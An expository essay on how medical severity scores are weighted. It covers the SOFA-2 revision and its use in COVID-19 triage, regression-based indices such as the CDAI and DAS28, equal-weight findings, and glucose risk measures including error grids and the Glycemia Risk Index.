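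Levels can also fall out of use. Under the original rules, 2 points for circulation required dobutamine or low-dose dopamine. As norepinephrine became the usual first choice, patients began to skip that level. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* that even a very small dose of norepinephrine scores 3 points. By the time of the revision, only 0.9% of patients had exactly 2 points for circulation.

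### The 2025 revision

The revision of the SOFA score used both an expert panel and patient records. *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* (Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel of 60 experts. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis of 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, during which 270,108 patients died.

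The work had eight stages. In the first three, the organisers chose the experts, who used a modified Delphi process to define failure of each organ and propose ways to measure it. Stage four used systematic reviews to settle questions such as which doses of norepinephrine are associated with which risks. In stage five, the panel agreed on a draft with eight organ systems, the original six plus the gut and the immune system. The draft was tested on about 2.1 million admissions in stage six. In stage seven, the panel reviewed the results in a third Delphi round and voted on the final version, which was tested on a further 1.2 million admissions in stage eight.

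In stage six, the researchers compared the experts' cut-offs with cut-offs derived from the data alone. They used classification and regression trees, a method that finds the value of a measurement that best separates patients who died from those who survived, splits the patients there, and repeats the search within each group. Where possible, they used the trees to find four cut-offs per measurement, to match the four steps of the score. They also compared three versions of the whole index: the panel's draft, the draft with adjustments suggested by the data, and a version with the cut-offs from the trees. Ranzani and colleagues report that the data broadly supported the thresholds from the second Delphi round.

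Under the protocol, a committee would discuss any conflict between content validity and predictive validity, and content validity would take precedence. If the experts rejected an item or level as a description of organ failure, it would be left out even if it predicted death better.

The rule keeps out variables such as age. Age predicts death well, and adding it would probably raise the AUROC, but being 80 does not mean that a patient's organs have failed. If predicting mortality always took priority, SOFA would gradually turn into another APACHE. The rule's drawback is that a committee makes the final decision. Besen and colleagues warned before publication that decisions made in the Delphi rounds would reflect the choice of panellists.

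The two rejected organ systems show how the panel applied the rule. It rejected the immune item because it concluded that white blood cell and lymphocyte counts did not adequately describe immune failure, even though both high and low counts were associated with death. The experts had wanted a gut item, but the panel dropped it because their proposed score had no association with death in the ICU in the one cohort with suitable data, 406,469 Austrian admissions.

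Content came first, but an item that satisfied the experts also had to bear some relation to death. This is stricter than the precedence rule suggests when read alone, because an item could be left out of SOFA-2 on the basis of mortality data even if the experts approved it. Gut failure can presumably matter to a patient without changing the chance of dying in the ICU. The gut score may also have been a poor measure, and a single cohort is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

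The AUROC for death in the ICU was 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original SOFA, with overlapping confidence intervals. Pooling the cohorts a second way gave 0.81 and 0.80. Ranzani and colleagues say they wanted to spread patients more sensibly over the levels, not necessarily to improve prediction. The spread clearly changed, with the share of patients given 2 points for circulation rising from 0.9% to 8.9%.

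The comparison of total scores covers fewer patients than the headline number of admissions suggests, because only about a million, in five of the ten cohorts, had data on all six systems. Even for these patients, the researchers counted missing measurements as normal, as APACHE had. Among the 116,481 patients with nothing missing, 19.3% died, compared with 9.5% of the million, and the median SOFA-2 total was 7 instead of 3. Doctors measure more in sicker patients, so the assumption is reasonable on average, but a low total can reflect either healthy organs or few tests.

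Several SOFA-2 points also depend on which treatments staff give. A patient on dialysis gets 4 points for the kidneys for as long as the treatment continues, even if the kidneys are recovering. The top two lung grades normally require advanced breathing support. SOFA-2 has substitute rules for hospitals that lack a treatment, such as scoring circulation by blood pressure alone. Where the treatment is available, two equally ill patients can still get different scores because their doctors made different choices.

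### What the revision did to individual patients

SOFA-2 changed many patients' totals but barely changed the AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. In American records of 289,000 patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that 49% had the same total under both versions, 40% had a lower total under SOFA-2, typically by 3 points, and 11% had a higher one, typically by 2. In Sweden, Helleberg and colleagues found that only 24.5% of first-day totals stayed the same, while 60.2% fell and 15.3% rose, yet the AUROC only went from 0.80 to 0.81.

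Ranzani and colleagues argue that SOFA-2 moved patients' scores in the right direction. In the American data, the death rate was 13.5% among patients who scored higher on SOFA-2 than on the original and 8.6% among those who scored lower. But it was only 4.7% among those whose totals matched, presumably because patients with little wrong score low on either version. Comparing the groups without holding severity constant therefore shows little about whether the changes were right.

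In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026) scored 134,528 admissions to 15 Japanese hospitals under both versions and identified patients whose two totals differed by at least 2 points. They then matched patients so that each group had the same distribution of totals on one version, and compared deaths in the ICU.

| Groups matched on | Original at least 2 points higher | Totals within 1 point | SOFA-2 at least 2 points higher |
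|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA-2 total | 9.0% died | 5.7% died | 5.0% died |
| Original SOFA total | 3.4% died | 5.0% died | 9.5% died |

Among patients with the same total on either SOFA-2 or the original, those with a higher score on the other version died more often. Ono and colleagues conclude that the two versions are complementary. That is fair, but any two imperfect measures of the same thing would give this pattern, because each captures some information that the other misses.

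The table gives slight evidence that SOFA-2 may be the better measure of how sick patients are. The gap in death rates between the outer groups is 4.0 percentage points when SOFA-2 is held fixed and 6.1 when the original is, although the other version's average total differs by about the same amount in both cases (5.5 and 5.3 points). SOFA-2 therefore seems to add more information to the original than the original adds to SOFA-2. However, the two rows come from different matched groups, and Ono and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

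In other results, SOFA-2 did no better than the original. Among the 3,635 Swedish admissions that started with at least 10 points on the original SOFA, the original had an AUROC of 0.64 and SOFA-2 had one of 0.62. Helleberg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two scores in the whole cohort from the second day onward. Deveci and colleagues also found no significant difference, with AUROCs of 0.845 for SOFA-2 and 0.843 for the original.

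The direction of the shift also varied by country. SOFA-2 lowered the median first-day total in Sweden from 6 to 5 but raised the average in Japan from 5.64 to 5.81. Doctors use a SOFA threshold of 2 points to diagnose sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Switching to SOFA-2 could therefore change who is diagnosed, by different amounts in different places.

The same total can also mean different things in different hospitals. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma, 2026) describes two hypothetical patients who both score 8. One is in a well-equipped hospital with ventilators, dialysis and quick laboratory results. The other has reached a district hospital in a poor country after a 48-hour delay, and no ICU bed is free. The second patient is probably much more likely to die. Because 88.7% of the data behind SOFA-2 came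 from high-income countries, the score's death rates may be misleading in the second hospital. Both scores could still accurately describe the condition of the patients' organs.

### Rationing in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, American states and hospitals drew up plans in case they ran out of ventilators and ICU beds. Many of the plans used SOFA, a score that describes organ failure, to estimate each patient's chance of survival, and ranked patients for treatment by that estimate. Soares and Dongelmans had already written that severity scores should not guide decisions about individual patients.

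SOFA was poor at predicting death among patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who were about to go on a ventilator. In *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality of Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia Requiring Mechanical Ventilation*, Raschke and colleagues (2021) found that its AUROC for death was 0.59, while the patient's age alone reached 0.66. Part of the reason is that everyone in the study was already gravely ill, with the same disease in the same organ. Similarly, in the Swedish data, SOFA-2's AUROC was 0.81 among all admissions but only 0.62 among those who arrived with high scores. Triage always involves choosing among patients who are similar in this way, so an index's accuracy across a whole ICU overstates how well it will work for triage.

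SOFA's errors also differed by race. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied about 113,000 Black and white patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. They found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. When they simulated a common triage plan, it wrongly kept about 9% of Black patients out of the highest priority group.

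SOFA has no item for race, so the bias must come from its other items, one of which is creatinine. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and Helleberg and colleagues note that SOFA does not separate long-standing organ damage from new failure. A patient whose creatinine has been high for years gets the same points as one whose creatinine rose to that level yesterday. Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out reduced the miscalibration.

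Defenders of triage by survival wanted to revise the plans. White and Lo, whose framework many hospitals adopted, replied in *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). They proposed correcting the scores of patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, giving extra priority to essential workers in high-risk jobs, and no longer using long-term life expectancy. They argue that hospitals can reduce unfairness while still aiming to save as many lives as possible.

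The reply addresses the bias better than the inaccuracy. An AUROC of 0.59 is only slightly better than a lottery's 0.50, which is a small benefit to weigh against a known racial bias. Ranking patients by age would be more accurate, but many people would object that it discriminates against the old, and greater accuracy does not resolve that objection.

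## Deriving weights from clinicians' ratings of whole cases

SOFA's builders seem never to have asked clinicians whether a failing liver is as serious as a failing brain. Policy capturing is a way to answer such questions without asking judges how many points a symptom deserves. The judges rate whole cases, and a regression on the features of those cases estimates how much each feature counted in the ratings.

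### From ratings to weights

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, sets out the procedure. A researcher records the same measured features for every case, and a judge gives each case one overall rating. Least-squares regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + error

Here x₁ to xₖ are the features of a case, b₁ to bₖ are their weights, and b₀ is a constant. Psychologists call the set of weights the judge's policy.

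Suppose a gastroenterologist rates four invented patients from 0 (well) to 100 (as ill as possible).

| Patient | Liquid stools a day | Pain (0 to 3) | Doctor's rating | Rating from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 32 | 31 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 28 | 27 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 46 | 47 |

The doctor's ratings average 39 for patients with six stools a day and 19 for those with two, so each extra stool adds 5 points. By the same arithmetic, each grade of pain adds 8. The fitted rule is 1 + 5 × stools + 8 × pain. The doctor never compared pain with diarrhoea, but the ratings imply that one grade of pain is as bad as 1.6 extra stools a day.

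The rule misses every rating by a point. The doctor may have been slightly inconsistent, or may believe that pain and diarrhoea together are a little less bad than the sum of the two. Four ratings are too few to tell which. Showing the doctor some of the patients twice would help, because it would reveal how much the doctor's ratings of the same patient vary.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. If the doctor had rated only A and D, the 36-point difference between them would fit weights of 5 for stools and 8 for pain, 9 for stools and 0 for pain, or 0 for stools and 18 for pain equally well. Real patients tend to resemble A and D because symptoms often get worse together. Researchers can invent cases in which the features vary independently, but those cases may combine symptoms in ways that doctors have never seen in a patient.

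The method does not require the doctor to do arithmetic. Dawes recounts that the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a judge's ratings without describing the judge's thinking. Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, had already suggested in 1923 using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

### The Crohn's Disease Activity Index

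Crohn's disease is a chronic inflammation of the digestive tract that flares up and dies down. In the 1970s, an American group planning drug trials needed one number for how ill a patient was. The group collected data from 187 visits by 112 patients (Best, Becktel and colleagues, 1976, *Development of a Crohn's disease activity index*). At each visit, staff recorded 18 variables and the attending physician rated how well the patient was doing overall. The group used a regression program to select a subset of the variables that predicted the physicians' ratings and met certain constraints. They then simplified the numbers to produce an eight-item index, the CDAI. The table is based on *Crohn's Disease*, a review written from a surgeon's perspective.

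| Item | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid or very soft stools | number in 7 days | 2 |
| Abdominal pain | 0 (none) to 3 (severe) each day, summed over 7 days | 5 |
| General wellbeing | 0 (well) to 4 (terrible) each day, summed over 7 days | 7 |
| Complications | one for each kind present: joint pain; skin or mouth lesions; eye inflammation; anal fissure, fistula or abscess; other external fistula; fever | 20 |
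| Opiates for diarrhoea | 0 or 1 | 30 |
| Abdominal mass | 0 (none), 2 (questionable) or 5 (definite) | 10 |
| Hematocrit | 47 minus the patient's value for men, 42 minus it for women | 6 |
| Body weight | percentage below standard weight | 1 |

A total of 150 or less indicates inactive disease, and totals above 450 occur in extremely severe disease. A patient who feels terrible every day for a week scores 4 × 7 × 7 = 196, which counts as active disease even with nothing else wrong. A fistula, an abnormal passage that can run from the bowel to the skin, adds 20 points, one fewer than three days of feeling "slightly below par".

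Few gastroenterologists would defend that last comparison if asked. As in APACHE III, an item's weight depends on what the other items already cover. If people with fistulas report feeling awful, the wellbeing item accounts for most of their effect on the ratings. A captured weight can therefore be a badly misleading measure of a symptom's importance.

The weights proved stable. In *Rederived values of the eight coefficients of the Crohn's Disease Activity Index* (1979), Best, Becktel and Singleton estimated them again from 1,058 visits in two trials. The new weights resembled the old ones, and totals under the two versions correlated very highly, so Best and colleagues advised keeping the original for comparison with earlier studies. The check was worth making because the first study had about 10 observations for each variable it considered, and Dawes estimates that regression weights need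 15 or 20 per item to do better than equal ones.

Scores can vary even when the weights are stable, because people may disagree about what to enter into the formula. *Use of the Crohn's disease activity index in clinical trials* (Freeman, 2008) describes an exercise in which five consultants and two research assistants scored the same written cases. For seven of the cases, their totals differed by between 166 and 430 points. When six experienced gastroenterologists questioned patients themselves, their totals for one patient differed by as much as 500 points. The gap between quiescent and extremely severe disease is 300 points. In another exercise, 15 specialists who scored a single case came within 71 points of each other, and observers agreed more closely if they discussed the terms beforehand.

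*Systematic review*, which covers 181 randomised trials in Crohn's disease, reports that the trials used 35 definitions of response or remission based on the index.

The more serious problem was what the index measures. *A prospective study comparing patient-reported outcomes in Crohn's disease* (Hoekman, Löwenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that the index correlates well with physicians' overall ratings but very poorly with the severity of disease seen on endoscopy, which is an important predictor of long-term outcomes. Best and colleagues had asked physicians how well the patient was doing, and the index is a good summary of their answers. But researchers running later trials also wanted to know whether a drug was healing the bowel, and no choice of weights could make the index show that when the physicians' ratings didn't track the inflammation.

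The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the development of new medicinal products* (2018) took effect in 2019. According to FDAnews' *EMA Adopts Revised Drug Development Guidelines for Two Inflammatory Diseases*, it discourages use of the Crohn's Disease Activity Index (CDAI) because of doubts about reliability and validity, and asks trials to show remission both in symptoms and on endoscopy. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Crohn’s Disease* (2022), keeps a CDAI below 150 as the test of symptoms but also requires success on endoscopy. It encourages companies to ask patients about symptoms the index omits, such as urgency. Some researchers have kept only part of the index, and *A patient-reported outcome measure comprising the stool frequency and abdominal pain items* evaluates one such measure.

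Results from GALAXI-2, a trial of the drug guselkumab, show why regulators want both tests. *Guselkumab in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* reports that 55% of patients on the higher dose had a CDAI below 150 at week 48, but only 38% had an endoscopic response. At least 17% of patients on that dose had therefore reached remission on the index without the required improvement in the bowel.

### Weights from treatment decisions

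Lupus specialists built the SLEDAI, an index of lupus activity, much as Best and colleagues had built theirs. They regressed experts' overall ratings on 24 signs and test results. In the resulting index, a seizure adds 8 points and a fever adds 1. The Glycemia Risk Index is a recent index of the same kind. The Disease Activity Score (DAS) for rheumatoid arthritis was based on what doctors did rather than on how they rated patients.

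*Judging disease activity in clinical practice in rheumatoid arthritis* (1990) reports on six rheumatologists who followed 113 patients for up to three years. The researchers inferred high disease activity when a doctor started a slow-acting antirheumatic drug, and low activity when a doctor stopped one because of remission or went at least a year without starting or changing one. Specially trained nurses made the measurements separately, and van Riel (2014) adds that the rheumatologists didn't know their decisions were part of the study.

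The researchers first grouped the many measurements into five factors, then looked for the combination that best separated periods of high activity from periods of low activity. They left out grip strength, partly because it also reflects joints that the disease has already destroyed. Dropping it cost no power to separate the groups. A final regression picked out four measurements. A later version, the DAS28, replaces the long joint examinations with counts of 28 joints:

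DAS28 = 0.56 × √(tender joints) + 0.28 × √(swollen joints) + 0.70 × ln(ESR) + 0.014 × general health

ESR is the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation, and general health is the patient's own rating from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). A patient with four tender joints, four swollen joints, an ESR of 20 and a rating of 40 scores 1.12 + 0.56 + 2.10 + 0.56 = 4.34. Scores above 5.1 indicate high activity, scores of 3.2 or less indicate low activity, and scores below 2.6 indicate remission. Because the formula uses the square root of the tender joint count, going from one tender joint to none lowers the score by 0.56, as much as going from sixteen to nine.

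Decisions have some advantages over ratings. They affect a real patient, and doctors who don't know they are being observed can't adjust their decisions to look better. The resulting score also did well in checks against the course of the disease. Van Riel describes a nine-year study in which joint damage progressed about half as fast in patients whose score stayed low as in those whose score stayed high.

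However, doctors decide on treatment for reasons other than disease activity. A patient may refuse a drug or fear its side effects, and under the study's rules a year without treatment would then count as low activity. Stopping a drug because of side effects fits neither the definition of high activity nor that of low activity. Doctors with better drugs might also have treated milder disease, which would have lowered the threshold for "high" activity.

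An index built from doctors' decisions also becomes harder to check once doctors use it. In one trial van Riel describes, doctors giving intensive treatment increased it whenever the DAS exceeded 2.4. New weights derived from such decisions would largely reproduce the old score.

As in Apgar's score, a good result on one item can cancel a bad result on another. A patient with ten swollen joints, no tender ones, an ESR of 5 and a general health rating of 10 scores about 2.15, which counts as remission. According to QxMD's *DAS28-CRP for Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a guide to a version of the score that uses a different blood test, almost 15% of patients at the remission cut-off still have at least two swollen joints, and a few have more than ten. Most rheumatologists would presumably not say that a patient with ten swollen joints is in remission. Fitting a regression to ordinary patients does little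 to reveal this problem, because tenderness and swelling usually occur together.

### Why a model of a judge can do better than the judge

When researchers compared judges with models of those same judges, the models usually performed better. This is evidence against letting doctors overrule the formula, although the example of a patient with ten swollen joints supports letting them.

Goldberg used data on 861 psychiatric patients with a known diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged each patient from the 11 scale scores of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by regressing their ratings on the scores, without using the diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The model was more accurate than the person for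 25 of the 29 psychologists. Even when the weights were estimated from only a tenth of the patients, the model did better than the psychologist on the rest in 72% of comparisons.

A model can be more accurate than its source because it is perfectly consistent. People get tired, bored and distracted, and rate the same case differently on different days. Goldberg made the comparison exact with a formula from earlier work on judgment:

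accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the features predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what the first sum leaves unexplained in the diagnoses and what the second leaves unexplained in the ratings, so it measures any skill the judge has at reading patterns that a weighted sum misses.

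On average, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which multiply to give the models' accuracy of 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so departing from their own weights lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07. They also saw some patterns that the models missed (C was 0.08), but this raised their accuracy by only about 0.05.

Averaging several judges also removes noise. The mean of all 29 psychologists' ratings had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical model, and a model of that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. Once averaging has removed most of the inconsistency, modeling the ratings adds little and still loses the judges' skill with patterns. The drawback of averaging is that every judge has to rate every case, whereas building a model requires their ratings only once.

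Goldberg could measure accuracy because he had the diagnoses. When ratings express a value, such as how bad it is to be in pain, there is no diagnosis to compare them with. The argument from consistency still has some force, since few doctors would defend rating the same case differently on Monday and Thursday. The pattern term is harder to dismiss, because the doctor may intend the departure from the weighted sum.

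Fitting weights to overall ratings can also lose useful information from the experts. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. The doctors knew which features to look for but combined them badly, so an index fitted to their overall ratings would probably have been useless for prediction.

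### When rough weights are good enough

If models do well because they are consistent, the judge's particular weights may not matter much. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by drawing the size of each feature's weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. They kept the sign of each weight correct, so that a higher value of the feature always moved the prediction in the right direction. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

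| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

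Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, and equal weights did better than both. In three of the four rows, equal weights also did better than weights fitted to the outcomes.

*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gave a mathematical reason why equal weights predict almost as well as the true ones. Suppose the items are uncorrelated and rescaled to the same spread, and each true weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If every item is given a weight of 0.5, the explained share of the variance in the outcome falls, for each item, by the square of the error in its weight. That square averages 1/48, so an index with k items loses k/48 on average. Wainer's own figure was k/96 because he did not divide his integral by the width of the interval, and Rozeboom notes that Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978. Even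 at k/48 the loss is modest. With three items, the true weights would explain 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%.

A medical example is the Harvey-Bradshaw index, which drops three of the eight items in the Crohn's Disease Activity Index and all of its weights. *An Overview of Tools to Score Severity in Pediatric Inflammatory Bowel Disease* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two indices.

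These results hold only if the items are on comparable scales, since otherwise the item with the widest range dominates the sum. A higher value on each item must also always be worse, whatever the other items show. APACHE's builders had to recode breathing rate to meet this condition. The items should also correlate positively with one another, or at least not negatively.

The last condition matters most for value judgments. If two items, X and Y, are on the same scale and have correlation r, then an index that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) have a correlation of (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r).

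| Correlation between the items | Correlation between the two indices |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

When the items rise and fall together, the two indices order cases almost identically, so the data give little evidence of which one a judge is using. This was the difficulty with patients A and D. But when one item improves as the other gets worse, as when a stronger dose brings more relief and more side effects, the same difference in weights can produce two unrelated orderings.

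In most close calls, each patient is worse off in some respect, as with the two newborns who tied on Apgar's score, so the ranking can depend on the weights. If one patient is worse off on every item, any positive weights give the same ranking.

Dawes's favourite success for equal weights shows the difficulty of choosing weights. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers counted all three equally. The city adopted a bullet that was better than the old one on every count, so the improvement didn't depend on the weights. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that there were eight bullets that no other bullet beat on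 both stopping power and harm, and the choice among those eight did depend on the weights. The two risks were also almost perfectly correlated, so counting all three equally gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power.

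## Scoring blood glucose: error grids and the Glycemia Risk Index

Weights matter most when reducing one risk raises another, as in insulin treatment. More insulin brings down high blood glucose (hyperglycemia), which damages the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels over many years, but it also makes low blood glucose (hypoglycemia) more likely, and a severe low can cause a seizure or death within hours. Measuring glucose control with a single number therefore requires deciding how to weight highs against lows. Researchers have asked diabetes specialists to make that judgment several times since the 1980s, and the answers have depended heavily on how they asked.

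### Error grids

The earliest of these judgments concerned glucose meters. A reading that is 20% too high does no harm if the patient would have done the same thing anyway, but it can be dangerous if it hides a low. In 1987, William Clarke and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a chart, now called the Clarke error grid, with the true glucose on one axis and the meter's reading on the other. They divided the chart into zones according to what a patient would do in response to the reading. In zone A, the reading is within 20% of the true value, or both values are below 70 mg/dL, and the patient treats correctly. In zone B, the error is larger but harmless. A reading in zone C leads to unnecessary treatment, and one in zone D hides a high or a low that needs treatment. A reading in zone E leads to the opposite of the right treatment, such as insulin for a patient whose glucose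 is already low.

Some of these zones share a border even though they differ greatly in risk. If the true glucose is 50 and the meter reads 70, the pair falls in zone A, because the patient would take sugar at either value. If the meter reads 71, the pair falls in zone D, because the patient is assumed to do nothing. Real patients don't change their behaviour so sharply at 70, and later grids smoothed out such jumps.

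| Grid | Judges | What they judged | Main flaw it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 1987 | its five authors | what treatment a reading would prompt, and whether that would do harm | percentage error ignores the consequences for the patient |
| Parkes (consensus), 2000 | 100 diabetes specialists | which of five risk categories an error belongs to, for type 1 and type 2 diabetes separately | few judges, and abrupt jumps between zones |
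| Surveillance, 2014 | 206 diabetes clinicians | the risk of errors in four treatment scenarios | outdated treatment practices and coarse zones |
| Diabetes Technology Society, 2024 | 89 experts in glucose monitoring | where to draw smooth zone borders on the surveillance grid | irregular borders, and no common standard for meters and continuous monitors |

The surveillance grid has 337,561 risk scores, one for every pair of true and measured values from 20 to 600 mg/dL. Nobody could rate that many pairs, so its developers calculated the scores from the clinicians' answers about the scenarios. The 2024 grid returned to five zones with straight borders. Its 89 experts redrew a map based on the earlier clinicians' ratings, so the new grid is not an independent check on those ratings.

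All four grids score the harm that clinicians expect, without requiring anyone to observe it. A clinician rating an error must imagine the patient, the treatment and what happens next, so the rating can change as treatments change. The grids also cover only measurement errors, not how bad it is for a patient's glucose to actually be 50 or 250.

### Two risk curves for a single reading

Nathan Hill and colleagues asked that question directly in 2007. Fifty diabetes professionals rated the risk of 40 different glucose concentrations, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers. They called the result GRADE, the Glycaemic Risk Assessment Diabetes Equation. Williams, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, give the formula as

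GRADE = 425 × [log₁₀(log₁₀ G) + 0.16]²

where G is glucose in mmol/L, which is the value in mg/dL divided by 18. (Their separate formula for mg/dL mistakenly multiplies by 18.) The curve touches zero at about 89 mg/dL and rises on both sides. A patient's score is the average over all their readings.

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues had developed a way to score glucose risk in 1997 without asking clinicians to rate anything. Low readings run from 20 to 70 mg/dL and high ones from 180 to 600, so ordinary statistics such as the mean and the standard deviation mostly reflect the highs. To correct for this, the researchers looked for a transformation that would put 20 and 600 at equal distances on either side of zero, and 70 and 180 as well. Those two requirements fix the exponent and the constant inside the brackets below. The multiplier in front sets the risk at the two extremes to 100.

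f(G) = 1.509 × [(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381], with G in mg/dL

risk(G) = 10 × f(G)²

The low blood glucose index is the average risk over all readings, with the risk set to 0 for readings above the zero point of about 112 mg/dL. The high blood glucose index is the same average, but with the risk set to 0 for readings below that point.

Symmetry here is a value judgment as well as a mathematical convenience, because it gives glucose values of 70 and 180 the same risk, about 8 on the 100-point scale. Hill's professionals evidently disagreed, because the GRADE curve gives 2 points at 70 and 11 at 180.

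### How 330 clinicians ranked 225 records

Both curves score one reading at a time. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a wearable sensor that records glucose every few minutes, and clinicians usually look at two weeks of its data at once. The standard report summarises those data in seven numbers. Five are the percentages of time that glucose is very low (below 54 mg/dL), low (54 to 69), in range (70 to 180), high (181 to 250) and very high (above 250). The other two are mean glucose and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

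Many clinicians rely on one of the seven, time in range (TIR). But an hour at 45 lowers TIR as much as an hour at 190 does. *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia* (Klonoff, Wang et al., 2022) develops a single number meant to match how experienced clinicians judge a whole record. Its method is a form of policy capturing, except that the clinicians ranked the records instead of rating them.

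The researchers collected 14-day records from 225 adults from four clinical trials, all of whom used insulin. The four patient groups were nearly equal in size. Of the three groups with type 1 diabetes, one used a hybrid closed loop (a pump that adjusts insulin automatically), one used an ordinary pump and one used daily injections. The fourth group had type 2 diabetes and used injections. The judges were 330 diabetes specialists from six continents who reported reviewing at least 20 CGM records a month.

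In a pretest, clinicians could compare five records at a time, so the researchers presented the records in blocks of five. According to Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control with CGM* (2022), each clinician ranked 15 records, which makes three blocks. Each record appeared in 22 blocks and got a rank from 0 to 4 in each. The researchers averaged each record's 22 ranks, sorted the 225 records by average, and turned each record's position into a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

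A record's rank within a block depends on the other four records, so a mediocre record looks good beside four terrible ones. A balanced design addresses this by having every pair of records appear together equally often. Klonoff and colleagues report that each pair appeared together twice, but that can't be true of all 225 records. A record that appears in 22 blocks of five is paired with other records 22 × 4 = 88 times, while pairing it twice with each of the other 224 would take 448 pairings, or 112 blocks.

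With 88 meetings, a record could meet 44 others exactly twice each. Judging from this arithmetic, the design may have consisted of five separate sets of 45 records, each with 198 blocks, which would also match the total of 990 blocks. If so, no block contained records from two different sets, and sorting all 225 records together assumes that the sets were equally good on average. Random assignment would make the sets roughly equal, but a record in an unusually poor set would still look slightly better than it should.

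The clinicians ranked the records "without additional instructions" on what good glucose control meant. One may have looked for the patient most likely to collapse that week, another for the one most likely to lose their sight in 20 years, and a third for the one whose insulin most needed changing. We can't tell from the ranks which criterion each clinician used. Leaving the criterion open kept the researchers from introducing their own view of what matters through the wording, but it also means that the weights below reflect a mixture of purposes.

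### From rankings to a formula

To decide which of the seven numbers to use, the researchers ran a principal component analysis, which finds groups of measurements that vary together. Very low time, low time and the coefficient of variation formed a hypoglycemia cluster, and the other four formed a hyperglycemia cluster. Two components accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in the seven numbers.

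Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, favoured a model with four inputs. The five time percentages add up to 100, so the researchers had to drop at least one. They dropped TIR because it was strongly correlated with time spent at very high glucose (−0.91), which several selection methods selected over TIR. They dropped mean glucose because it was the least informative input. They dropped the coefficient of variation partly for statistical reasons and partly because a clinician can't act on it as directly as on time spent at low glucose.

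They then regressed the clinicians' percentiles on the remaining four percentages. The coefficient for low time was 0.8 of the one for very low time, and the coefficient for high time was half the one for very high time. They used these ratios to define two components:

Hypoglycemia component = very low + 0.8 × low

Hyperglycemia component = very high + 0.5 × high

A second regression, on the two components, gave weights of 3.0 and 1.6. Multiplying out gives the Glycemia Risk Index:

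GRI = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

Any result above 100 counts as 100. In the paper's example, a patient's glucose is very low 5% of the time, low 10%, very high 15% and high 20%. The GRI is 15 + 24 + 24 + 16 = 79, and TIR is 50%.

| Measure | Share of variance in the clinicians' percentiles explained | Typical error, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| TIR alone | 82.4% | 12.2 |
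| TIR and time below 70 together | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| GRI | 90.4% | 9.0 |

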